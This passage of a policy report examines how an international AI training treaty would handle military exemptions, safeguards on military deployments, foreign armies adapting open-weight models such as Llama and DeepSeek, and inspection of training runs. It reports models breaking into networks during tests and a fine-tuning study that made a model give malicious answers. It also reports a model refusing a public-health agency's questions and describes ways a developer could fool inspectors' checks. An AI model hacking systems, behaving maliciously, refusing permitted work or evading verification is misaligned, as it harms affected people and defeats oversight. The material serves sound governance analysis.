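The most useful part of the nuclear rule for an AI treaty is its treatment of enrichment. Enrichment produces fuel for both power stations and submarines, so the negotiators kept it under safeguards regardless of the customer. Pretraining is similar, since C's run produces the weights that both the public and the army will use. A treaty that copied this rule would exempt the army's use of M, and perhaps its fine-tuning of M on classified data, but not the pretraining run of 10^27 operations. A ministry couldn't change that by ordering the model in advance, just as a navy can't take enrichment out of safeguards by ordering the fuel.

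The comparison has limits because a model can be in military and civilian use at the same time. Uranium in a submarine reactor can't also be in a power station, so the agency can suspend safeguards "only while" the material is in military use and resume them later. C can copy M in minutes, and the copies can serve an army and a hospital at once. A similar rule for M would have to apply from the first civilian copy, even while the military copy stayed in service. The agency can also compare the weight of declared fuel with what comes back, but an inspector has no equivalent way to confirm that C has stopped using a file.

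The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts countries without nuclear weapons and lets the recognised nuclear powers run military programmes outside these rules. An AI treaty, by contrast, would have to restrict the United States and China themselves, and each would have good reason to resist a limit that covered its own military pretraining.

### Declaring a run before it starts

A treaty could require a government to claim any exemption before training begins, stating the size of the run, its location, who is paying and whether the developer plans a commercial release. This would rule out exemptions based on a contract signed on day 100 or a military purpose declared afterwards. C and its government could still sign a false contract in advance, but if they declared M a purely military model and C sold it commercially a month later, other countries could cite the dated declaration.

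Australia's submarine agreement has such a condition. According to the Australian mission, Britain and the United States may transfer nuclear material only after Australia has its paragraph 14 arrangement with the agency. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that South Korea effectively needed an arrangement to get American fuel. In both cases a supplier can refuse to deliver. A country that imports its AI chips might face similar pressure, but the United States, which dominates their design, would not.

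### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause denies an exemption to an arrangement that satisfies the wording of a rule but exists mainly to escape it. Many tax treaties have one called the principal purpose test, which lets a country refuse a tax benefit if obtaining it was one of the main reasons for a transaction, unless granting the benefit fits the treaty's purpose.

The test for M would be whether C would have trained it without the ministry. Useful evidence would include C's sales forecasts, its release schedule, the ministry's share of the cost, and whether the contract let C sell the model. If C paid for everything and had already set a launch date, the military label would be hard to defend. C and the ministry could prepare for the test by leaving a launch date out of their documents, so the clause would work best against careless or late attempts to claim the exemption.

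The larger difficulty is deciding who applies the clause. If each government applies it to its own companies, it will seldom rule against itself. An international body would need to see defense contracts, and the AUKUS dispute suggests that governments would resist. In that dispute, Britain told the IAEA Board that political interference would weaken the agency's "independence and technical authority". That is a reason to leave negotiations to the agency's technical staff, but a ruling on whether a contract is genuine would be a judgment about a government's motives.

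A treaty could avoid some of this by basing the exemption on facts instead of motives. Any commercial sale of M could end the exemption, whatever the parties intended, and selling a model trained on M's outputs could count as selling M. But a ministry that had built a model for defense in good faith couldn't later release it to hospitals without putting its country in breach, unless the other parties agreed.

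### The commercial cost of staying off the market

If a release rule works, sheltering becomes expensive for C. It would have spent $1.1 billion on computing for a model with one customer, while its rivals sold models to millions of people. At Anthropic's May 2026 sales rate, a $200 million contract paid in full would be worth less than two days of sales. Frontier models also lose their lead quickly, so after a year's wait M might be behind the models its competitors had released in the meantime.

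The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models adds to the cost of a military-only model, because it makes the department depend on companies that keep competing for civilian customers. A model that never reached the public would not face that competition, and the government would have to pay for each replacement.

Governments can also keep a model off the market. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that users abroad lost access to Fable 5 until 1 July under the US export controls of June 2026. But the government able to keep M off the market would be the one that had declared it military, and it might prefer to let C sell it.

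The commercial cost is therefore a real obstacle only where a release rule exists and other countries can enforce it. It is also smaller for a developer that a state owns or subsidises, since the government can make up for lost sales. C could also recover much of its money without selling M, by using M to build the next model it sells.

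## Do safety obligations follow a model into military deployment?

A developer that can't afford to build a model for the military alone will sell the same one to civilians. Suppose the parties to the example treaty let company C do this with model M, on condition that C tests M for dangerous abilities, keeps its safeguards working and reports serious incidents. C can do all of that on its own servers. Whether C must and can do the same for the copy on a classified network depends on what the law requires, what C has promised in its own safety framework, what the contract says, and whether C can still see or change anything once M is running there.

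### Duties in law

Current laws put most safety duties on the developer, and the developer keeps those duties when an army becomes a customer. In the European Union, C would probably still have to assess and reduce the risks of M as a model, because the AI Act's military exemption covers AI systems, not models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding.

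These duties concern M in general and have little to do with the army's copy. Both laws largely exclude the army's own use, and neither allows a regulator to inspect a classified network. C could comply with both without knowing anything about how soldiers used M.

### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have each published a safety framework that lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and respond. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the text.

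A company can test a model for dangerous abilities before handing over a copy, and the result is the same whether the customer is civilian or military. Safeguards are harder to keep in place, because many of them work only while the company runs the system. Once the customer runs the model on its own servers, the company may be unable to identify and ban abusive users or update its filters.

The developers make their more specific commitments on defense work in contracts, usage policies and announcements. OpenAI wrote that it was unwilling "to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often and relied on two contractual prohibitions. Much less is public about which safeguards Google and xAI kept for GenAI.mil.

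In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute doubt that such frameworks belong in defense at all. They point out that engineers traditionally begin with a limit on acceptable risk that society has agreed on, then write a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system stays within the limit. Google DeepMind's framework instead used the safety case to help set that limit. Other companies made claims without numbers or definitions, for example that a model would not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Companies have revised their frameworks since the paper appeared, but the broader objection still applies. A framework written to prevent catastrophes does not establish whether a model is reliable enough to recommend a target.

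### What Anthropic could see and change

The best evidence about a model on a classified network comes from the August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's favour, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed technical facts that the government did not dispute.

Anthropic protects commercial Claude in three ways: it trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps only some of these protections. Its monitoring safeguard gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts, so only the government has this record of risky requests.

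The model doesn't change after delivery, so its behaviour doesn't drift from what testers saw. But Anthropic can't access it to fix a flaw and would have to train a replacement.

Only the contract remained, and it worked only if someone told Anthropic what was happening. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Michael presented this as a demand for a role in military decisions, but it could equally have been a way to make the prohibitions more flexible. Either way, the arrangement relied on the Pentagon to recognise that a planned use was prohibited and call Anthropic.

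### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI tried to avoid this weakness by keeping control of the system. Its cloud-only agreement lets it run the safety stack and update the classifiers itself, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

This arrangement is much closer to an ordinary civilian service than Claude Gov is. If it works as described, OpenAI could keep a promise to run filters or look for misuse after the handover, while Anthropic could not.

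Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He wrote it the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and OpenAI announced its deal, so he was not a neutral judge. But other reasons to doubt the arrangement don't depend on his opinion.

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. This is a good argument about drones that must keep working after they lose their radio link. But a weapon that stays connected could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, and there OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers and the contract.

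Classifiers also can't always tell how an answer will be used. A request to rank ten buildings by military importance could have the same wording whether it comes from a planner who will check the answer or from software that will act on it immediately. Cleared researchers might be able to find out which, but "in the loop" could mean anything from reading live prompts to attending a monthly meeting. The blacked-out oversight section of the contract might describe their role.

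OpenAI's right to terminate the contract helps only if the company discovers a breach and is willing to act on it. In deciding whether to terminate, it would have to weigh the government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

### Safeguards as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon argued against Anthropic that a supplier could disable or alter a model during a military operation, and a developer that keeps control of its safeguards may also face this argument. Anthropic showed in California that it couldn't do this, but OpenAI says it can change the classifiers between the military and its models.

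The D.C. Circuit treated safeguards as a possible danger when it upheld the other designation of Anthropic. The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also gave weight to two past episodes, one in which Claude turned down questions from an agency's researchers and another in which Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required proof of malicious intent.

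The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the government cited repeatedly in the California case. The California court found that Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts because the CDC was using the commercial version. If this was the same incident, a civilian product's refusals at a public-health agency helped justify excluding its maker from defense contracts.

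*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government, in its November response to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Other developers may disagree, because on the majority's reasoning, every refusal that C leaves in the government version of M could count as evidence that C is an unreliable supplier. A treaty that required C to keep its safeguards in place could put C in conflict with its largest government customer.

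*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the military control the safeguards itself. The state would control what the system refuses, which model version it runs, the logs and the final approval of any action, and commercial models would become replaceable parts. Wei and Shu stress that a supplier can limit a military's choices unintentionally, for example through an update that changes which requests a model will process. The paper is conceptual and does not test the design. Under this design the supplier would have few continuing duties, so a treaty would have to place those duties on the state.

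### Which parts of a safety report carry over

Developers usually publish a safety report with a major model. C's report on M would describe the commercial version, and some of its results would also apply to the government version.

| Part of C's report on M | Does it hold for the government version? | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and computation | Yes | Nothing done after pretraining |
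| Tests of dangerous abilities | Largely, as a minimum | Fine-tuning that adds abilities |
| Tests of refusals | Only if C leaves refusals alone | Training the model to refuse less often |
| Tests of filters | Only if the same filters run | A different safety stack |
| Tests for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for | Uncertain | Any further training |
| Monitoring and bans on users | Only if C runs the service | Hosting by the military or a contractor |

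Tests of dangerous abilities carry over best because most of those abilities come from pretraining, which both versions share. The results are most useful if C ran the tests with refusals and filters removed, because they would then show what M can do for anyone who gets past the safeguards, or for a customer whose version never had them.

They are still only a minimum. Anthropic says Claude Gov is better than the commercial model at interpreting complex cybersecurity data, so the commercial model's results on cyberattack tests might understate what Claude Gov can do. C would have to repeat the tests in any area where it had added training. A biology result would probably still hold if the extra training covered only languages and intelligence reports.

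Refusal test results carry over least well from one deployment to another, as the CDC's trouble with the commercial Claude suggests. Filter test results depend on how the model is installed. For example, the success rate of more than 99% for Fable 5's new classifier would not apply to the same weights without it.

Further training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. On a set of questions the researchers selected, all unrelated to code, the altered model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to teach a security class. The altered model still refused most openly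 harmful requests, so a refusal test alone would have missed much of the change.

The experiment used deliberately bad training data, so a developer that fine-tunes a model on intelligence reports may not see a similar effect. But C couldn't assume that, and would need to rerun its behavioural tests on the government version even if it had trained that version only to read a new kind of document.

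Safeguards last longer when developers build them into pretraining. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues, also in 2025, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text about dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pretraining. These models were much smaller than frontier models, and they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. If the result holds at M's scale, the army's copy would also lack any knowledge kept out of M's pretraining, however C changed that copy's refusals.

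### Do military tests replace the developer's?

A defense ministry could reply that it doesn't need C's safety report, because it tests weapons and software under its own rules. American law gives this argument some support. The D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

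The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI's contract still cited its January 2023 version in February 2026. The directive requires testing, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It is department policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive parts of it.

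The directive also doesn't cover many of the military's uses of language models. It applies to weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities. An analyst who asks M to summarise reports on a suspected enemy base isn't operating a weapon system, even if a commander later attacks the base.

The Pentagon has other tests for such uses. Before the department approves a new Claude model, it and the cloud providers try the model on prompts that mimic real work and compare the answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. They examine the version soldiers will use, whereas C's public report would not. The department also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting its Top Secret clearance, though that was a check on the company's security.

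The government claimed in court that Claude might hide biases or backdoors inside a "black box", but its records didn't explain why its own tests would miss them, which weakened its case. If the tests are good enough to replace C's safety duties, the black-box argument is much weaker. Otherwise, the military has no obvious substitute for C's work.

Khlaaf and Myers West agree that military standards should apply, but argue that the Pentagon has not applied them to general-purpose models. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and no test exists for a generic vehicle. A language model's score on puzzles or general knowledge is likewise poor evidence of whether it can find targets safely. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to develop a way to evaluate these models, chose general tests of capability over established safety engineering.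 Its successor promised "rapid user-centric experimentation" but gave few details about testing.

Engineers use safety integrity levels to state how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. Level 1 permits a failure rate of 1 to 10%, and level 4 permits no more than 0.01%. A filter that stopped just over 99% of attacks would reach level 2. Even that comparison overstates the filter's reliability, because attackers look for the attempts that work, while a faulty valve fails at random.

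The tests of Claude described in court address part of this criticism because they imitate real uses. But Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick for safety, arguing that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. The court record also contains no maximum failure rate. A secret standard may exist, but Khlaaf and Myers West warn that corporate secrecy and military classification together prevent outsiders from finding out.

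### Reporting an incident

Suppose the army's copy of M helps plan a strike and wrongly identifies a building as an arms depot. The operators would probably know about the error first, and they would report it to their own commanders. C would find out if the ministry told it, or if its staff ran the system and noticed.

Developers must report some incidents to civilian authorities. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A developer in Anthropic's position, unable to see prompts, might never discover an incident to report. A developer in OpenAI's position might discover one, but its cleared staff couldn't lawfully send classified details to a state emergency office.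 SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity could also keep the strike out of one of the law's main categories of incident.

Other reports required by contract would go to the Pentagon. Its standard purchasing rules require contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The agreements with AI developers are exempt from many of those rules, so the duty would apply only if the parties wrote it into the contract. It would cover a theft of M's weights from C's network but not a wrong answer from M about a building. The incident channel between the United States and China is for governments, not developers.

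The 2025 agreements require the companies to provide risk forecasts, but these are advice about future models and go only to the customer. Khlaaf said independent assessment would serve the public better, according to the AI Now Institute. She pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. If Claude Gov did the same from a classified network, the evidence would be in logs that Anthropic can't read. Unless the victim noticed, the public would learn of it only if the government chose to disclose it.

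## What happens when a foreign military adapts an openly released model?

Anthropic couldn't read the prompts that the Pentagon sent to Claude Gov, but it knew who its customer was and could negotiate with it. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually has no dealings with the people who use them. Any armed force can download the weights, train the model further and run it on its own computers. In the best-documented early case, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) made ChatBIT from Meta's Llama.

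### ChatBIT

In 2024, six researchers presented ChatBIT, a chatbot designed to analyse news and other public information about military subjects, in a Chinese defense journal (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*). They considered existing language models too prone to inventing facts. Two of the six worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at two civilian universities. The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model they called "LLaMA-13B".

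Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers adapted. In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama. The name in the Chinese abstract also suggests it was the first version.

The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot made from the same Llama model, and reported that ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures. All four count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are weak evidence for the claim that ChatBIT gives "more accurate and reliable" information. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, includes an example from the Chinese paper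 in which both chatbots were asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, and ChatBIT described the lab's work correctly while Vicuna did not.

Some press coverage made ChatBIT sound much stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* credited it with about 90% of GPT-4's performance. According to Cheung, that figure is a claim about Vicuna. The Chinese researchers did not compare ChatBIT with GPT-4 in the results they summarised.

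Nothing published shows that a military unit used ChatBIT. The paper reports a benchmark comparison and lists strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses to explore. Reuters could not confirm the model's abilities. Cheung's article also covers a simulation in which engineers at a state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings, which raised the simulated pilot's score by 25 to 31%. One of his headings describes such models as "deployed", but the military examples under it are simulations.

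Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the researchers' 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what their work had achieved. The researchers did add little, but they didn't need to add much because Meta had already paid for the pretraining.

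Pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama model took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations by the European Commission's formula, using Cheung's figure of one trillion training tokens. Assuming the 100,000 records averaged 500 tokens each, one pass over them took about 3.9 × 10^18 operations by the same formula, a twenty-thousandth as much. One Nvidia A100 chip running at half its peak speed could do that in about seven hours.

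### Chinese military demand for DeepSeek and Qwen

By 2025 Chinese developers were publishing strong open-weight models, and the PLA was seeking them in public tenders. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months for tools built on DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders but only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

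In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a closed network for practicing attacks and defense, that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, describes both requests, along with one for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The paper argues for tighter controls on chip exports.

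In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Llama that the company trained further on its own reasoning model's answers. If the laboratory meant that one, it wanted to run an American base model that a Chinese company had adapted.

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a further report on PLA procurement. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a secondhand summary, the PLA has explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks for software development and AI agents. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another developer, but did not say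 what they discussed. The summary quotes the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so the committees probably relied on the Anhui notice too, and the two accounts should not count as independent evidence of the request in that notice.

PLA researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Some praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Chinese chips. Others, at an army artillery academy, judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles and found that the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau describe adoption as "nascent".

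There is much less public evidence about other armed forces. Mistral publishes many of its weights, but France's agreement with it is a contract with the developer. Meta has extended its permission for American agencies to some allied governments, but this doesn't show that any of them have used it.

### What procurement notices can and cannot prove

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They warn that the requests don't show whether anyone built a working system that the military adopted. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none were classified. Outsiders can't easily check the study's reading of the requests, because they are no longer online and the study doesn't cite individual documents.

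A contract award is stronger evidence than a request because it shows that a supplier won the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards in the same two years and found that state-owned companies and research institutions led. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. Both findings can be right, since they cover different years and products.

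| Evidence | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | ChatBIT | Researchers built and tested a model | Whether any unit used it |
| Request for bids | The cyber range in Anhui | A unit wanted a product of this kind | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | DeepSeek tools from private firms | A supplier won the work | Whether the product worked or entered service |
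| Statement by a user | A senior engineer at a state fighter-aircraft institute who said his team used DeepSeek | Use in the defense industry | How much the team relied on it, and any use in combat |

Procurement records also can't establish how large Chinese military use is. Dozens of notices in six months is few for a platform that posts about 25,000 a day, but classified purchases would not appear there at all. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, accordingly considers it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defense industry have used generative models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools, but only "likely" that the PLA has bought generative AI for intelligence purposes.

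The evidence strongly indicates that the PLA wants to use openly released models and is experimenting with them, but it does not show that any of these models has changed how the PLA fights.

### American use of open weights

The US military has adapted open-weight models too. In November 2024, when Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies, the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned on military doctrine and related material for use in controlled government environments. It was built on Llama 3, which anyone could download. The announcement shows that a product existed but, like a Chinese award notice, does not show how much soldiers used it.

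OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Their licence, Apache 2.0, doesn't ban military use. That November, Wired reported that some defense contractors were testing them, partly because they could run on computers cut off from the internet. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement includes a cloud-only condition, but OpenAI can't impose it on a copy of gpt-oss that a contractor has already downloaded.

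The May 2026 agreements for classified networks included two companies associated with open weights. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family of models, and Reflection has said it intends to publish its models. The Pentagon did not specify in its announcement which models either company would supply. If Reflection publishes the model it supplies, the Pentagon will be running the same base model that any other army can download.

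Open weights also avoid the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic. No company can alter or withdraw a copy that the military runs on its own machines, and an Apache licence gives the developer no say over individual uses. The military would still depend on whoever trained the model. It would also be fully exposed to the risk raised in *Mind the Gap* that adversaries could search the published weights for weaknesses.

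### Why a download is not a contract

In the ChatBIT case, Meta lacked the leverage of a company that supplies the Pentagon. It had sold nothing to the Academy of Military Science, so it could not refuse payment, close an account or withhold updates. It learned of the model from a published paper and from reporters who had read it.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". Meta could have sued over the breach, but it would have needed a Chinese court to rule against the country's own military researchers, and even a victory would not have erased their copies. Many newer models come without such a ban. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits any use.

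Often a company other than the developer supplies the model to the military. Cheung and Lau report that Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose computing systems use mainly Huawei chips, won one of the largest PLA contracts in their study. A firm like this can install DeepSeek's weights without DeepSeek helping or even knowing about the contract. A government that wanted to hold someone responsible would have to pursue the installer, which answers to the army that hired it.

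It is also hard to trace a model forward from its release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by March 2026. Even when a derivative is public, its developer may not say which model it was built on. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. People discovered this by inspecting its configuration files, which outsiders cannot do for a model on one of the PLA's isolated networks.

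Keeping the weights private reduces military reuse but doesn't end it. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe training on the outputs of American models, and found that military-linked researchers used the technique widely. Researchers in a PLA intelligence unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least watch for suspicious accounts and close them, which Meta could not do with the copy of Llama behind ChatBIT.

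### Company C publishes model M

Suppose C has trained M under the treaty's conditions on testing, safeguards and incident reports. C then publishes the weights, and the army of another country, B, downloads them.

| Duty | B's army uses M under a contract with C | B's army downloads M |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | C, before delivery | C, before publication |
| Keeping safeguards working | C or the army, depending on who runs M | Only the army can |
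| Reporting serious incidents | C, if it can see them | Only the army can |
| Ending the supply after misuse | C can refuse updates and support | Nobody can |

After publication, C can fulfil only the first duty, so it has to do everything else the treaty requires before the upload. Tests would have to measure what M can do with its refusals removed, since B's engineers can train them away. Knowledge that C left out of the pretraining data would also be harder for B to restore, if O'Brien and colleagues' results with small models hold for large ones.

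B has very few obligations under the treaty. Its army can fine-tune M on its own reports with far less computation than the treaty's limit, so B benefits from a training run ten times over the limit without doing any training that the treaty covers. If B never joined the treaty, it has no obligations under it.

Adding C's operations to B's would make matters worse. B's version would then total slightly more than 10^27 operations, but the army could claim the military exemption. A hospital in B that fine-tuned M to read medical scans would have the same total and no exemption, so the treaty would forbid its version while permitting the army's. A rule like the European Commission's one-third threshold would avoid banning the hospital's version, but it would leave the army's version outside the treaty as well.

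### Does publication count as military supply?

The strongest reason to treat publishing a model as supplying it to armies is that military use is foreseeable. After the 2024 reports, no large developer could plausibly claim to be surprised that armies download open-weight models. But by the same reasoning, every open release would count as a delivery to every army, even if no army wanted the model. Schools and arms makers get the same file, and C does nothing different for either.

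Export rules generally do not restrict published model weights. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but not published ones. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists the ability to cross borders without an export licence as an advantage of open weights for China.

A treaty could distinguish publishing a model from helping an army use it. Uploading M would not count as military supply, but C would become a supplier if it sent engineers to B's army, fine-tuned M for it or published a version designed for targeting. This test would be easier to verify, because contact between a developer and an army leaves traces that a download does not. An inspector would want to ask about the reported visits to Zhipu, for example, although visits alone don't show that Zhipu helped anyone.

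Supplying a military could reasonably add to C's duties, but it should never exempt C from the limit on training. If publishing a model counted as supplying the military, and the treaty exempted models supplied to the military, C could exempt any model by putting it online and pointing to the armies that had downloaded it.

### Should a treaty regulate the release itself?

C controls M only until publication, which is easy to observe, unlike most of what a treaty might regulate. Inspectors can see that a file is available for download without access to a data centre. A release rule would also cover the gap that the ChatBIT case exposed. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, criticises global AI governance bodies for paying too little attention to military use of open models.

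But open release has large benefits, mostly for people with no connection to armed forces. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine and retrain the weights, which the experiments on removing dangerous biology from training data required. Users also keep what they have downloaded, so no government could have cut everyone off from an open-weight model as the June 2026 export controls did with Fable 5. Countries without a frontier developer gain the most. For example, Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen.

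Luong argues that Chinese developers also benefit, because wide adoption brings them improvements from outside and helps them stay close to the frontier with fewer chips. That gives China a reason to resist a release rule, although its standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them.

A ban on publication would also do little to keep models from the military of the developer's own country. DeepSeek could give its weights directly to the PLA, just as American companies already install theirs for the Pentagon. The ban would mostly cut off armies, hospitals and universities in countries with no frontier developer. The United States and China would keep the strongest military models and could decide which allies to share them with.

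Training Llama-13B, the base of ChatBIT, took less than a thousandth of the example treaty's limit of 10^26 operations. The chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 come to roughly 5 × 10^24 operations at half the peak speed of an H100, or a twentieth of the limit. A release rule that applied only above the limit would not have covered either model. A rule strict enough to cover Llama-13B would have stopped a chatbot that was probably never used outside the laboratory, but it would also have prevented the publication of a great many ordinary models.

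So the known cases are weak evidence for regulating releases in general. The better argument concerns models the size of M, which might give any army or criminal group the kind of ability to find software vulnerabilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Releasing such a model by mistake can't be undone. A treaty that permits a training run above its limit could reasonably treat publication as a separate decision and require C to justify it with test results from the finished model.

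## Can inspectors check civilian development of a model with secret military uses?

Test results for a finished model help a treaty only if outsiders can confirm that the developer trained that model as declared. Suppose again that the example treaty lets company C train model M if C tests it and reports serious incidents, and limits every other training run to less than 10^26 operations. Both the public and the army use M. Inspectors from other countries have to check C's work without learning the army's secrets.

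### What inspectors would need to confirm

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this kind of inspection down into four claims:

- C really carried out the training it declared.
- The resulting model has the properties the treaty requires.
- C's known data centres did no other large job.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre that could do one.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so an inspection is about as good as its weakest part.

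To check the claims, inspectors need records of chips and data centres, training logs, proof that the logs match the weights, and a way to test the model. Baker and colleagues consider only jobs that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, because much smaller jobs could go undetected within the measurement error. M's training is far above that scale. Fine-tuning the government version would occupy about 2,600 chips for three months, which is near the bottom of it.

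### Matching the logs to the weights

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment. During training, C saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and runs each one through a standard function that turns the file into a short string. C gives the inspectors the strings and keeps the files. Changing a single weight would change the string, so C can't swap in a different checkpoint later. Nobody can work out the weights from the string.

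A commitment proves that C kept the same file, but C could have committed to files that no training run produced. The inspectors therefore repeat parts of the training:

1. C commits to its code, data and checkpoints.
2. The inspectors then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. C loads those checkpoints, and the data used between them, into a secure cluster of chips that both sides guard.
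4. The inspectors repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint and compare the result with the later one, allowing for small random differences between runs.

Suppose C saves 10,000 checkpoints, one about every 34 minutes. Each interval then covers 10^23 operations, which 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could repeat in a little over two days at half their peak speed. If C had faked a tenth of the intervals, inspectors who checked 30 intervals chosen at random would miss every fake only about 4% of the time. The 30 checks would take 0.3% of the computation used for M, though 1,000 chips would need 70 days to do them. Storage is a larger burden. If M has 2 trillion weights of two bytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 40 petabytes, not counting the working data needed to resume training.

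Baker and colleagues describe several ways to fool this check. C could join records from different runs, with so few false joins that random sampling would probably miss them. The inspectors would need a test that takes little compute and can be run on every interval, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights. C could also design its data or starting weights to steer training towards a result it had already chosen. Requiring a random starting point and a random order of data makes that much harder. But the order can't be random in reinforcement learning, where the model often generates its own data during training.

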